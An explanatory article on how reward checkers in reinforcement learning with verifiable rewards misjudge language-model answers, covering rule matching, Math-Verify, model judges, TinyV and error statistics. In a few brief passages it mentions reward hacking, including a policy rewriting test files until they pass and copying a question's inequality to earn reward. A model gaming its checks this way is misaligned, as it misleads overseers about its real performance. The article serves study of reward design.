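# Errors in the reward checkers used to train language models: answer-matching rules, model judges and unit tests

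## How a checker turns an answer into a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, usually mathematics problems with known answers and programming exercises with tests. The model attempts a problem, and a program called the checker (papers mostly say "verifier") decides whether the attempt is right. In the basic version, the checker gives a reward of 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for an answer it rejects. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely.

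The method relies on the checker being right, but checkers have faults, like other software. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives a simple example: "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares strings of characters may treat them as different. Their survey covers 58 studies of checker errors. The effects of these errors on training range from almost nothing to complete collapse.

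### Where the method came from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the first widely used chat assistants. In that earlier technique, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second neural network (the reward model) on those comparisons, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The Tülu 3 training recipe, which the Allen Institute for AI published in late 2024, replaced the reward model with a programmatic check and gave RLVR its name. RLVR is usually used with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper in early 2024. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, combined RLVR with GRPO and made the approach popular.

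*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a first version of the model that was trained with rule-based rewards alone, without the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Guo and colleagues preferred rules because they had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large training runs, meaning that the language model finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model also takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. They did use reward models to train R1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked hacking. These are reasonable arguments against learned rewards,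 but they leave open how accurate the rules are, since a rule that is hard to fool can still reject many correct answers.

### The training loop

A training step begins with a batch of problems. For each problem the policy, which is the language model in training, writes several complete answers independently. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. R1-Zero's steps used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, so 512 answers. The checker assigns a reward to every rollout, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with the rest of its group:

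$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $m$ is the mean reward of its group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero. The update then raises the probability of the tokens (words and word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with a negative one. A cap on each change keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much. The updated policy generates the next batch of answers, so a checker's mistakes on one batch affect which answers it scores later.

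Older algorithms compared each answer's reward with a forecast from a second network, the critic. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training runs, Verma (2026) points out that a critic is usually about as large as the policy and can make its own errors. The group mean needs no extra network. It also adjusts for difficulty, because every rollout in the group is an attempt at the same problem.

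If three of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, a checker that makes no errors gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to an unnecessary one.

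These figures use the population standard deviation, as does the numerical example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The sample version, which divides by seven instead of eight, would give +1.21 and −0.72. Some recent work, such as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which here would give +0.625 and −0.375. The signs, which determine what training reinforces, are the same in all three versions.

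### Three kinds of checker

An answer-matching rule extracts the final answer from the rollout, often from a box that the prompt asks for. It then standardizes the answer's notation and compares it with a stored reference answer. If the reference is "1/2", a rule that converts fractions to decimals will accept "0.5" but will probably reject "one half".

A model judge is another language model that receives the reference, the policy's answer and usually the question, and outputs whether the two answers are equivalent. Given the reference "the reaction rate doubles", it can accept "the reaction runs twice as fast", which string rules would miss. The drawback is that the wording of an answer can affect its verdict.

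Unit tests check code by running the policy's program on prepared inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. For example, an exercise might ask for the largest number in a list, and every list in the tests might contain a positive number. A program that starts its running maximum at zero will pass all the tests, but it will return 0 instead of −3 for the list −3, −7.

### False positives, false negatives and J

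A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker rewards, such as the faulty maximum program. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, such as "one half". The false-positive rate is the share of *wrong* answers that the checker rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of *correct* answers that it rejects. Neither rate is a share of all answers.

Many papers report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it is less stable because it depends on how good the policy is. For example, if a checker has both error rates at 10% and a weak policy gets 100 of 1,000 answers right, the checker accepts 90 correct answers and 90 wrong ones, for a precision of 50%. When the policy later gets 800 of 1,000 right, the same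 checker accepts 720 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and its precision is 97%.

Youden's index, or J, combines the two error rates:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to measure how well a checker distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. A checker with J = 1 makes no errors. At J = 0, it accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about correctness. Below zero, it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. The checker in the example has J = 0.8 throughout.

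A wrong answer earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, and a correct answer earns an average of 1 minus the false-negative rate. J is the difference between these two averages. Subtracting the group mean removes whatever the two have in common, so the policy can learn only from the difference. When the checker's errors are random, J controls how fast the policy learns.

This reasoning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, which is not true of many real errors. If a checker rejects every decimal, its average J over a large problem set may be well above zero, but on a problem where the policy always answers in decimals, the false-negative rate is 100% and J is zero or below.

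Gupta and Joshi also distinguish the training reward, which the checker gives and the training log records, from the true reward, which the designer intends. The true reward is what a trusted checker would have given the same answers. Someone watching a run normally sees only the training reward, and false positives can raise it while the true reward stays the same.

### What a single mistake does to a group

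If the checker rejects one of the three correct answers in the earlier group of eight rollouts, the mean reward drops to 0.25. The rejected answer gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the five wrong ones, so training makes it less likely. The other two correct answers now get +1.73 each. Training still favours correct answers overall, and it reinforces the two accepted ones more strongly than before.

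If the checker instead accepts every correct answer and one wrong one, the mean is 0.5. The accepted wrong answer gets +1.00, the same as each correct answer, and the other four wrong answers get −1.00.

| Group of eight | Mean reward | Advantage of accepted answers | Advantage of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct, no error | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Three correct, one of them rejected | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 (includes one correct answer) |
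| Three correct, one wrong answer accepted | 0.5 | +1.00 (includes one wrong answer) | −1.00 |
| One correct, no error | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| One correct, and the checker rejects it | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| None correct, one wrong answer accepted | 0.125 | +2.65 (the wrong answer) | −0.38 |

When the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, a mistake shifts the misjudged answer's advantage by 7/8 and that of each of the other seven answers by 1/8 in the opposite direction.

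Checker mistakes do the most damage on hard problems. When a group of eight contains a single correct answer, that answer should get +2.65, the strongest push in the table. If the checker rejects it, all eight rewards and advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. When a checker rejects one correct answer in ten at random, a group with one correct answer loses its whole signal 10% of the time. A group with three correct answers loses at least one of them 27% of the time, but loses all three only 0.1% of the time. False positives can likewise distort training on problems that the policy cannot solve at all. With a false-positive rate of only 1%, about 8% of all-wrong groups of eight and about 15% of all-wrong groups of sixteen will contain at least one accepted answer.

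Groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker makes no errors, because easy problems produce all-correct groups and very hard ones produce all-wrong groups. Verma describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The run looked so broken that Verma's team had written the order to stop it, yet the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. A reader of such a log can't tell whether every answer in a group was wrong or the checker rejected the only correct one.

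Many training set-ups save computation by discarding groups in which every answer receives the same reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), for example, describes a buffer that collects only samples with nonzero advantage and triggers an update once it is full. Because the filter relies only on the checker's verdicts, it will discard a group whose one correct answer was a false negative and keep a group of wrong answers that includes one false positive.

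### "Correct" is itself a choice

All of these definitions assume that what counts as a correct answer is already settled. Usually only the final answer has to be correct, and a model can reach it through bad reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a physics question about pairs of magnets. The model correctly chose option B, but its derivation said that the first pair attracted because a north pole faced a south pole. The picture showed two south poles facing each other, which repel. A checker that compares only the chosen option gives this response a reward of 1.

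Multiple-choice questions make it easy to pick the right option through flawed reasoning. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) splits the chance of this into random guessing and a systematic preference for the right option. Adding more options reduces guessing, but does less to reduce the preference when the wrong options are so weak that the policy can eliminate them without solving the problem.

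Wrong steps are fairly common in solutions that reach the right answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 mathematics solutions by the model Qwen3-8B, with each step judged separately. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong and would have received the same positive reward as the rest. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and training would have penalised them.

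Training on final answers does not necessarily improve the reasoning behind them. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that RLVR on problems with images raised answer accuracy, but the share of answers that were both correct and supported by their reasoning stayed at the base model's level, an average of 47.4% over five benchmarks. A reward based on ranking each problem's correct candidates against one another raised that share to 54.7%. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar result with rewards that grade the derivation. Solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid argument fell from 175 to 50, though some less serious faults became more frequent.

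Whether the magnet answer counts as a checker error therefore depends on what the designer wants to reward. It is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi point out, but not if a correct final answer is enough. Most studies of checkers define errors by the final answer alone, so a checker with a false-positive rate near zero in those studies can still reward a good deal of bad reasoning.

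### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi find four places where errors can enter even after the definition is settled. The first is the reference answer key, which may be wrong or may list only one of several acceptable answers. If the key is wrong, a checker that compares answers with it perfectly still gives the wrong reward.

Next, the checker has to find the final answer before it can compare anything, and a missing box or an unexpected closing sentence can make this fail. Changing only the extraction method can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. If a rollout hits the length limit before reaching its conclusion, there is no answer to extract, and a reward of zero may penalize reasoning that was going well.

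The comparison or test itself can also fail, such as when a string-matching rule misses an equivalent form of the correct answer, a model judge wrongly grades a paraphrase, or a test suite doesn't include a list of negative numbers among its inputs.

The surrounding software is the last of the four. A correct but slow program can exceed a time limit, and a crashed test environment can return a failure unrelated to the answer. More seriously, in coding tasks, if the policy's program can write to the test files, it can change the tests until they pass.

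## Rule-based matching and the correct answers it rejects

Answer-matching rules seldom reward a wrong answer, but they often reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a rule checker that rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, and accepted no wrong ones. Its J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was therefore about 0.9. Rules do worse outside mathematics. In a study by Huang and colleagues, also covered in the survey, rules accepted an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

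### From a response to a verdict

A rule checker applies the same steps to every response. A typical example is ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a module of a reinforcement learning framework. Its developers adapted it from the evaluation code of Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model. The module extracts the answer, normalizes it, and compares it with the reference first as text, then as a number, then as an algebraic expression.

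The code first looks for the answer in the last box in the response. If there is no box, it looks for the words "the answer is", and if those are missing too, it takes the last number. A correct response that has no box and ends "So it's 1/9" fails because the code extracts 9. A correct answer can also be rejected if it is split across several boxes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives the example of a list of four coordinate pairs that a strict script rejected when the model put each pair in its own box.

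How a checker extracts the answer from a response can affect the score more than how it then compares that answer with the correct one. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) scored the same MATH-500 responses from the model Qwen3-8B with three sets of rules. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3's earlier training had taught it to put answers in boxes. Rules that looked only for the requested line scored the model at 18.55%. Accepting boxes as well raised the score to 78.15%, and comparing the answers algebraically instead of as text raised it to 96.35%.

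Normalization removes differences that don't affect the meaning. ModelScope's code deletes spaces, line breaks, trailing full stops, dollar signs and degree marks. It also turns number words into digits and removes a long list of units, which includes "monkey", "toy" and "soldier" as well as metres and hours. If the developers forget a variation, correct answers written that way get no reward. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026), the training checker failed to remove one form of the degree mark, so it rejected 62° when the reference answer was 62. Correcting this changed only 237 of 57,600 verdicts (0.4%), all from incorrect to correct, but the error recurs whenever the policy writes an answer in that form.

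If the two normalized strings are identical, the code accepts the answer. A checker that stops at this step rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", so the code goes on to compare the answers in other ways.

The numerical comparison treats two plain numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, which allows for rounding. It fails when the code misreads a number. For example, many Europeans write 2.5 as "2,5", but the code treats the comma as a thousands separator and reads 25.

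The last comparison uses SymPy, an open-source algebra library. SymPy subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero, which lets it match √8 with 2√2, or (x − 1)² with x² − 2x + 1. Sets and lists are harder to compare this way, because if the reference is "1, 3" and the policy writes "1 and 3", SymPy has no algebraic expression to simplify. When SymPy can't parse an answer, ModelScope's code catches the error and returns "not equal", so the answer gets a reward of 0.

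Rules meant to accept more correct answers can also accept wrong ones. The list of units contains single letters such as "a" and "c", so the code reduces both "a+5" and "c+5" to "+5" and treats them as equal. To match percentages with decimals, it also accepts the reference answer multiplied or divided by 100, so 500 passes when the correct answer is 5.

Developers can find many of the cosmetic failures before training by testing the parser on reformatted reference answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested its parser on all 1,819 reference answers from two benchmarks, each written in six cosmetic variations, including one with a trailing full stop. The parser graded every variation correctly, but a test like this covers only the variations that somebody thought of.

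### Math-Verify and its settings

Many projects use a ready-made library instead of writing their own rules. The best known is Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, which extracts an answer, converts it to a SymPy expression and compares it with the reference answer. It can match {1,3} ∪ {2,4} to {1,2,3,4}, which is the same set.

Hugging Face built Math-Verify after users complained about its public ranking of models. The old rules required every response to end with a particular sentence, and they could not handle sets, matrices or rounding. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that re-scoring all 3,751 models in the ranking raised the average score on hard mathematics problems by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models usually box their answers and the old rules did not cover boxed answers.

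The user has to choose whether Math-Verify extracts LaTeX, the typesetting notation in which models usually write mathematics, plain expressions such as "1/2", or both. The LaTeX setting works only inside mathematical delimiters, so it extracts nothing from a bare "x = 1". Hugging Face recommends using both settings, but advises turning off some of the automatic repairs when the library supplies training rewards, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX.

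Math-Verify deliberately rejects some correct answers. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, it accepts the interval (1, 2), but if the reference is the interval, it rejects the inequality. This prevents a policy that is asked to solve an inequality from earning the reward by copying the inequality from the question. However, a policy that solves the problem but writes the solution as an inequality also gets no reward.

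A checker's error rate can change during training even if its code does not. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also scored Qwen3-8B after it was trained to write shorter responses. The model had switched to simpler notation and used the "Answer:" line more often. Its score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the strictest rules but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% with Math-Verify. Part of the fall came from Math-Verify failing to extract words, letters and some other answers from the "Answer:" line. A second extraction pass recovered 3.23 points, nearly all of the apparent loss.

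### Certifying errors without a human judge

Counting false negatives normally requires someone to decide whether each rejected answer was correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this by rewriting the reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop after 1/2. If the checker rejects the rewrite, the rejection must be a false negative. The opposite test changes the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, so any acceptance must be a false positive.

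Xin's September 2026 audit applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. The table shows how often each configuration accepted an equivalent rewrite, counting only the answer forms it is supposed to handle.

| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Inputs that received a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer derived from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% |
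| Text, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% |

The 41-point spread is not a ranking of the software. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the default for Math-Verify, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default uses both kinds of extraction. Each of the two Math-Verify rows may therefore describe the library with only one of its two default kinds of extraction turned on. The four percentages also come from somewhat different sets of inputs, because the configurations are meant to handle different forms. 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the SymPy configuration moved slightly ahead of the text normalizer.

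Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy string handling, which is easy to fix, and not difficult mathematics. But half of the rewrites in the test changed only whitespace or punctuation, so they were bound to cause many of the failures. The configuration rejected these rewrites about as often as it rejected rewritten sets (37.2% and 37.5%). In training, each form's share of the failures would depend on how often the policy writes it.

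The audit also distinguishes rejecting an answer from crashing on it. The SymPy configuration accepted every equivalent rewrite for which it returned a verdict. It failed only by returning nothing, as it did for every set and every unreduced fraction such as 12/36. The text normalizer always returned a verdict, but some were wrong. Both kinds of failure may affect the policy in the same way, since many training programs turn a crash into a reward of 0. Developers need to fix them differently, though, with a better parser for the SymPy configuration and better comparison rules for the text normalizer.

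### A tolerance that accepts wrong answers

The SymPy configuration has a second fault, which makes it accept wrong answers. Like ModelScope's code, it allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000. With a reference answer $r$, it accepts any number $a$ for which

$$|a - r| \le 0.0001 \times |r|$$

The permitted error is 0.05 for a reference of 500, so 501 fails, but it is 1 for a reference of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. For a reference of one million, the checker accepts any whole number within 100 of the correct answer.

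Xin tested this with answers that were wrong by exactly 1. The checker accepted all of them when the reference answer was 10,000 or more and rejected all of them when it was smaller. The overall false-positive rate was 16.0%, but this depends on how many of the reference answers were large. The other three configurations rejected all of these wrong answers.

An error of 1 is a natural mistake in a counting problem, so a policy could earn this reward without unusual behaviour. Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove the fault while keeping the tolerance for decimals.

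### False negatives in real responses

Certified rewrites can show that a checker has a fault, but not how often the fault occurs in practice. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead studied answers that a model had written. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model attempt each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times, then collected the 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule checker, had rejected.

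Two other language models re-examined these rejections, and both judged the answer correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these cases by hand and found one mistake. They also found three problems whose reference answers were wrong.

The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, and it is much larger than the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems give about a million responses. If most of the answers Prime Verifier accepted were correct, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers, which is close to the 10.4% on MATH-500.

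The researchers sorted the causes into seven classes. Differences in language were the most common, followed by formatting and then notation.

| Cause | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | $2^{-2/3}$ | $1/\sqrt[3]{4}$ |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
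| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbol | … + πk | … + nπ |

Punctuation matters less in these results than in Xin's audit, but both the checkers and the methods differed. A program can add a full stop without any risk of changing the meaning, but it can't paraphrase as safely, so an audit that uses only rewrites certified to preserve meaning will miss most errors caused by differences in wording.

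Whether some of the examples count as errors also depends on what the designer wants to reward. A strict teacher might not accept 85.71 for 600/7, because it is rounded. Math-Verify is designed to reject answers like the notation example.

### What the false negatives cost in training

Xu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 5,000 hard problems from the same collection. They used GRPO with groups of eight rollouts and assigned the rewards with Prime Verifier. Afterwards, they used language models to re-judge the rollouts and find the verifier's errors.

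By the end of training, 46.7% of the problems had produced at least one false negative for the first model, and 50.5% had for the second. The errors did the most harm early in training, when Prime Verifier found no correct answer in 50% of the groups and the re-judging found none in only 35%. In the 15% of groups that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once but received no reward. The gap narrowed later in training, perhaps because the policy had learned to write answers in forms that the checker accepts.

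Xu and colleagues also prove that the policy moves further in one step with true rewards than with rewards that contain false negatives, provided that its success rate rises at every step but never doubles. They measure this movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The result is consistent with false negatives slowing learning, although a larger step is not always better.

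Their remedy, TinyV, is a small model judge that rechecks the answers Prime Verifier rejects. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong ones. TinyV reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". Because it rechecks only rejected answers, it can reduce false negatives but cannot remove false positives, and it adds a new false positive whenever it accepts a wrong answer.

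For the main comparison, the researchers chose 5,000 problems known to produce false negatives. The table gives the trained models' accuracy in per cent. The researchers assembled HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems, because the answers are hard to check with rules.

| Model and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
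| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |

TinyV added about 2.7 points on average and increased the time per training step by only 6%. A version that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict performed about as well, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

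Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math. Without that benchmark, the average improvement is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other three benchmarks may understate the benefit, since Prime Verifier graded them and could also reject correct answers. Still, false negatives seem to have mainly lowered performance on the kinds of answer that the checker could not recognize, and to have done little harm to general mathematical ability. The choice of training problems also favours TinyV, because an ordinary set would contain fewer errors for it to correct.

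Leaving out problems that are hard to check takes fewer resources, but it can produce a weaker model. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems with simple answers, mostly plain numbers, it scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the model trained on the harder problems with the faulty checker. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that the choice between rules and a model judge mattered much more when training on answers that are hard to verify than on competition problems with numerical answers.

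Other work has found that training can tolerate an imperfect checker, but this doesn't contradict the TinyV result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that its experiment replaced the judge behind every verdict, whereas TinyV rechecks only rejections. The paper does not dispute that reducing false negatives helps.

### Do the errors come in clusters?

The effect of false negatives also depends on how they are distributed within a group. Random errors will rarely affect every correct answer in a group that has several, but if those answers share a form the checker can't parse, it will reject them all.

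Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight responses from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The measure is the intraclass correlation. A value of 0 means that an error on one answer gives no information about the other answers in its group, and a value of 1 means that the checker gets either the whole group right or the whole group wrong. Xin's estimate is 0.530. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight answers with this correlation carry as much information about the checker's errors as

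$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.530} \approx 1.70$$

independent answers.

The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from about 0 for answers with units and 0.09 for answers with stray whitespace to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This may be because whitespace varies from one response to the next, while the eight responses to a problem about square roots will mostly contain a square root.

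However, differences in difficulty between problems could produce the same correlation. Suppose that the errors on each problem are independent, but the error rate is 10% on half of the problems and 90% on the other half. Pooling all the groups then gives an intraclass correlation of 0.64. Xin acknowledges this but does not try to separate the two explanations.

Another reason for caution is that Xin computed the correlation from the rule checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, without using the human labels that the paper collected for another purpose. The verdicts alone don't show whether a rejected answer was correct or wrong, and wrong answers naturally cluster on hard problems. The 0.530 is therefore weak evidence about how strongly false negatives cluster.

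To test how much the choice of rules would change the training signal, Xin also scored the same groups with four configurations, ranging from exact text matching to one that handles fractions, percentages and reordered lists, and recalculated the advantages each time. Even between the two configurations that differed most, the advantage had the opposite sign for only 0.18% of answers, and only 0.83% of groups contained such an answer.

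For most groups, the choice among these four configurations would hardly matter, partly because about 65% of the groups received identical rewards throughout and so carried no signal. The four configurations can agree and still be wrong, for example when they all reject the same correct paraphrase. In a sample of 5,556 answers that Xin selected partly because the rules disagreed on them, exact matching agreed with human labels 75.9% of the time, and matching after basic normalization agreed 89.5%.

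## Language models as equivalence checkers

Model judges accept many correct answers that rules reject, but they can accept incorrect responses that hardly any rule would, including some that contain no answer. Judges differ in which error they make more often, and a judge that grades ordinary answers accurately can still ruin a training run.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives the question, the reference answer, the policy's response and instructions for comparing the answers. The instructions in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) are typical. The judge must compare only the final answers, ignore differences in formatting, and reject any response that is unclear or incomplete. It replies YES or NO, and a YES earns the reward.

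Developers also decide how much of the response the judge sees. If they pass on only the boxed answer, they have to extract it first, and extraction can fail in the same ways as it does for answer-matching rules. If they pass on the whole response, the judge has to find the final answer in a long text. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the responses collected from the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 4,553 tokens.

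A judge that knows the subject can match answers that look different, such as "NaCl" and "sodium chloride". In one of Li and colleagues' physics problems, the reference answer is $y = \frac{2}{3}x - \frac{20}{3}$ and the model's answer is $x = \frac{3}{2}y + 10$. Both equations describe the same line, but a rule that compares their right-hand sides will find different expressions.

The correct verdict can also depend on the question. If it asks how far a temperature fell, "5 degrees" and "−5 degrees" may both be correct. If it asks the policy to simplify 12/36, the answer "12/36" is wrong even though it equals the reference answer, 1/3. An algebra library accepts it because it checks only whether the two numbers are equal. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 30 such patterns that cause judges to make mistakes.

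Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than judging it without one, because a judge with no reference has to solve the problem itself or find the mistake in the solution. Gupta and Joshi cite one such judge whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger, perhaps because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. The judge also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

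### Prompted and trained judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, that follows written instructions. A trained judge is usually a smaller model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of verdicts, as Xu and colleagues did for TinyV. These examples often come from a larger model. The xVerify judges were trained on examples from GPT-4o, and Tencent trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. The smaller judge takes less compute to run, but it may copy the larger model's mistakes.

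Trained judges can depend heavily on the prompt they were trained with. Liu and colleagues tried several judges on a different benchmark also called VerifyBench, by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025). xVerify and the Tencent judge worked with their usual prompts but did not follow the instructions at all when given that benchmark's own prompt.

Generative judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, while discriminative judges output only the verdict. (Zhao and colleagues call both kinds generative because both produce text.) When Li and colleagues limited the output to 8 tokens, the judges that reason first, including the Qwen3 models, returned no valid verdicts. These judges need more tokens to reach a verdict, so each reward takes longer to compute.

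### How accurate judges are on disputed answers

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called VerifierBench from answers that are hard to judge. They collected more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models and had three sizes of Qwen2.5 judge each one. They discarded the responses on which the three agreed and had DeepSeek-V3 judge each remaining response under several prompts. People then labelled about 5,000 responses on which the verdicts still conflicted. Removing near-duplicates among the wrong answers left 2,817 items, of which 39% were correct.

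They published accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but the two error rates follow from these. If $T$ is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and $E$ is its total number of errors, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T + E}$$

For example, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 66.6% on the 900 mathematics items, so it made 301 errors. Together with its F1 score of 42.0%, this implies that it accepted about 109 correct answers. Repeating this calculation for each subject and comparing the total with the 1,092 correct answers in the benchmark gives the approximate rates below.

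| Judge | Average accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.1% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 9% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 16% | 32% |
| xVerify-8B (trained) | 80.8% | 11% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 8% | 40% |
| CompassVerifier-3B (trained) | 85.0% | 14% | 17% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 90.8% | 10% | 10% |

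The two weakest judges in the table do no better than a checker that rejects every answer, which would be right on 61% of the items. The error rates are also much higher than they would be on ordinary answers, because the researchers kept the cases on which other judges had disagreed. This selection particularly disadvantages Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, because the researchers used those two models' conflicting verdicts to choose the items.

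Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the CompassVerifier judges from Qwen2.5 models on data from the same collection, labelled under similar rules, which gave the judges an advantage. Most of the gain came from this basic training, which brought the 7-billion-parameter version to 84.0%. Adding rewritten formulas and examples of known judging errors raised that to 87.5%. The trained judges' lead did carry over to Yan and colleagues' benchmark, where CompassVerifier-32B reached 89.7% on the hard subset and DeepSeek-V3 81.8%.

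Accuracy also varied with the type of answer. GPT-4.1 judged 89.4% of the multiple-choice items correctly, but only 68.6% of the formulas and 64.1% of the numerical answers. CompassVerifier-32B was less accurate on formulas (79.9%) and numerical answers (80.9%) than on multiple-choice items (96.2%).

Rules can still be more accurate than a model judge on simple answers. Xin tested CompassVerifier-3B on 2,367 answers from a small policy, favoring cases on which rules disagreed, and the judge matched human labels 94.9% of the time. A numerical rule did better than the judge on small plain numbers (99.2% against 97.9%) and on answers with units (100% against 94.6%). But the rule could give a verdict on only about a third of all the answers, so it can't replace the judge.

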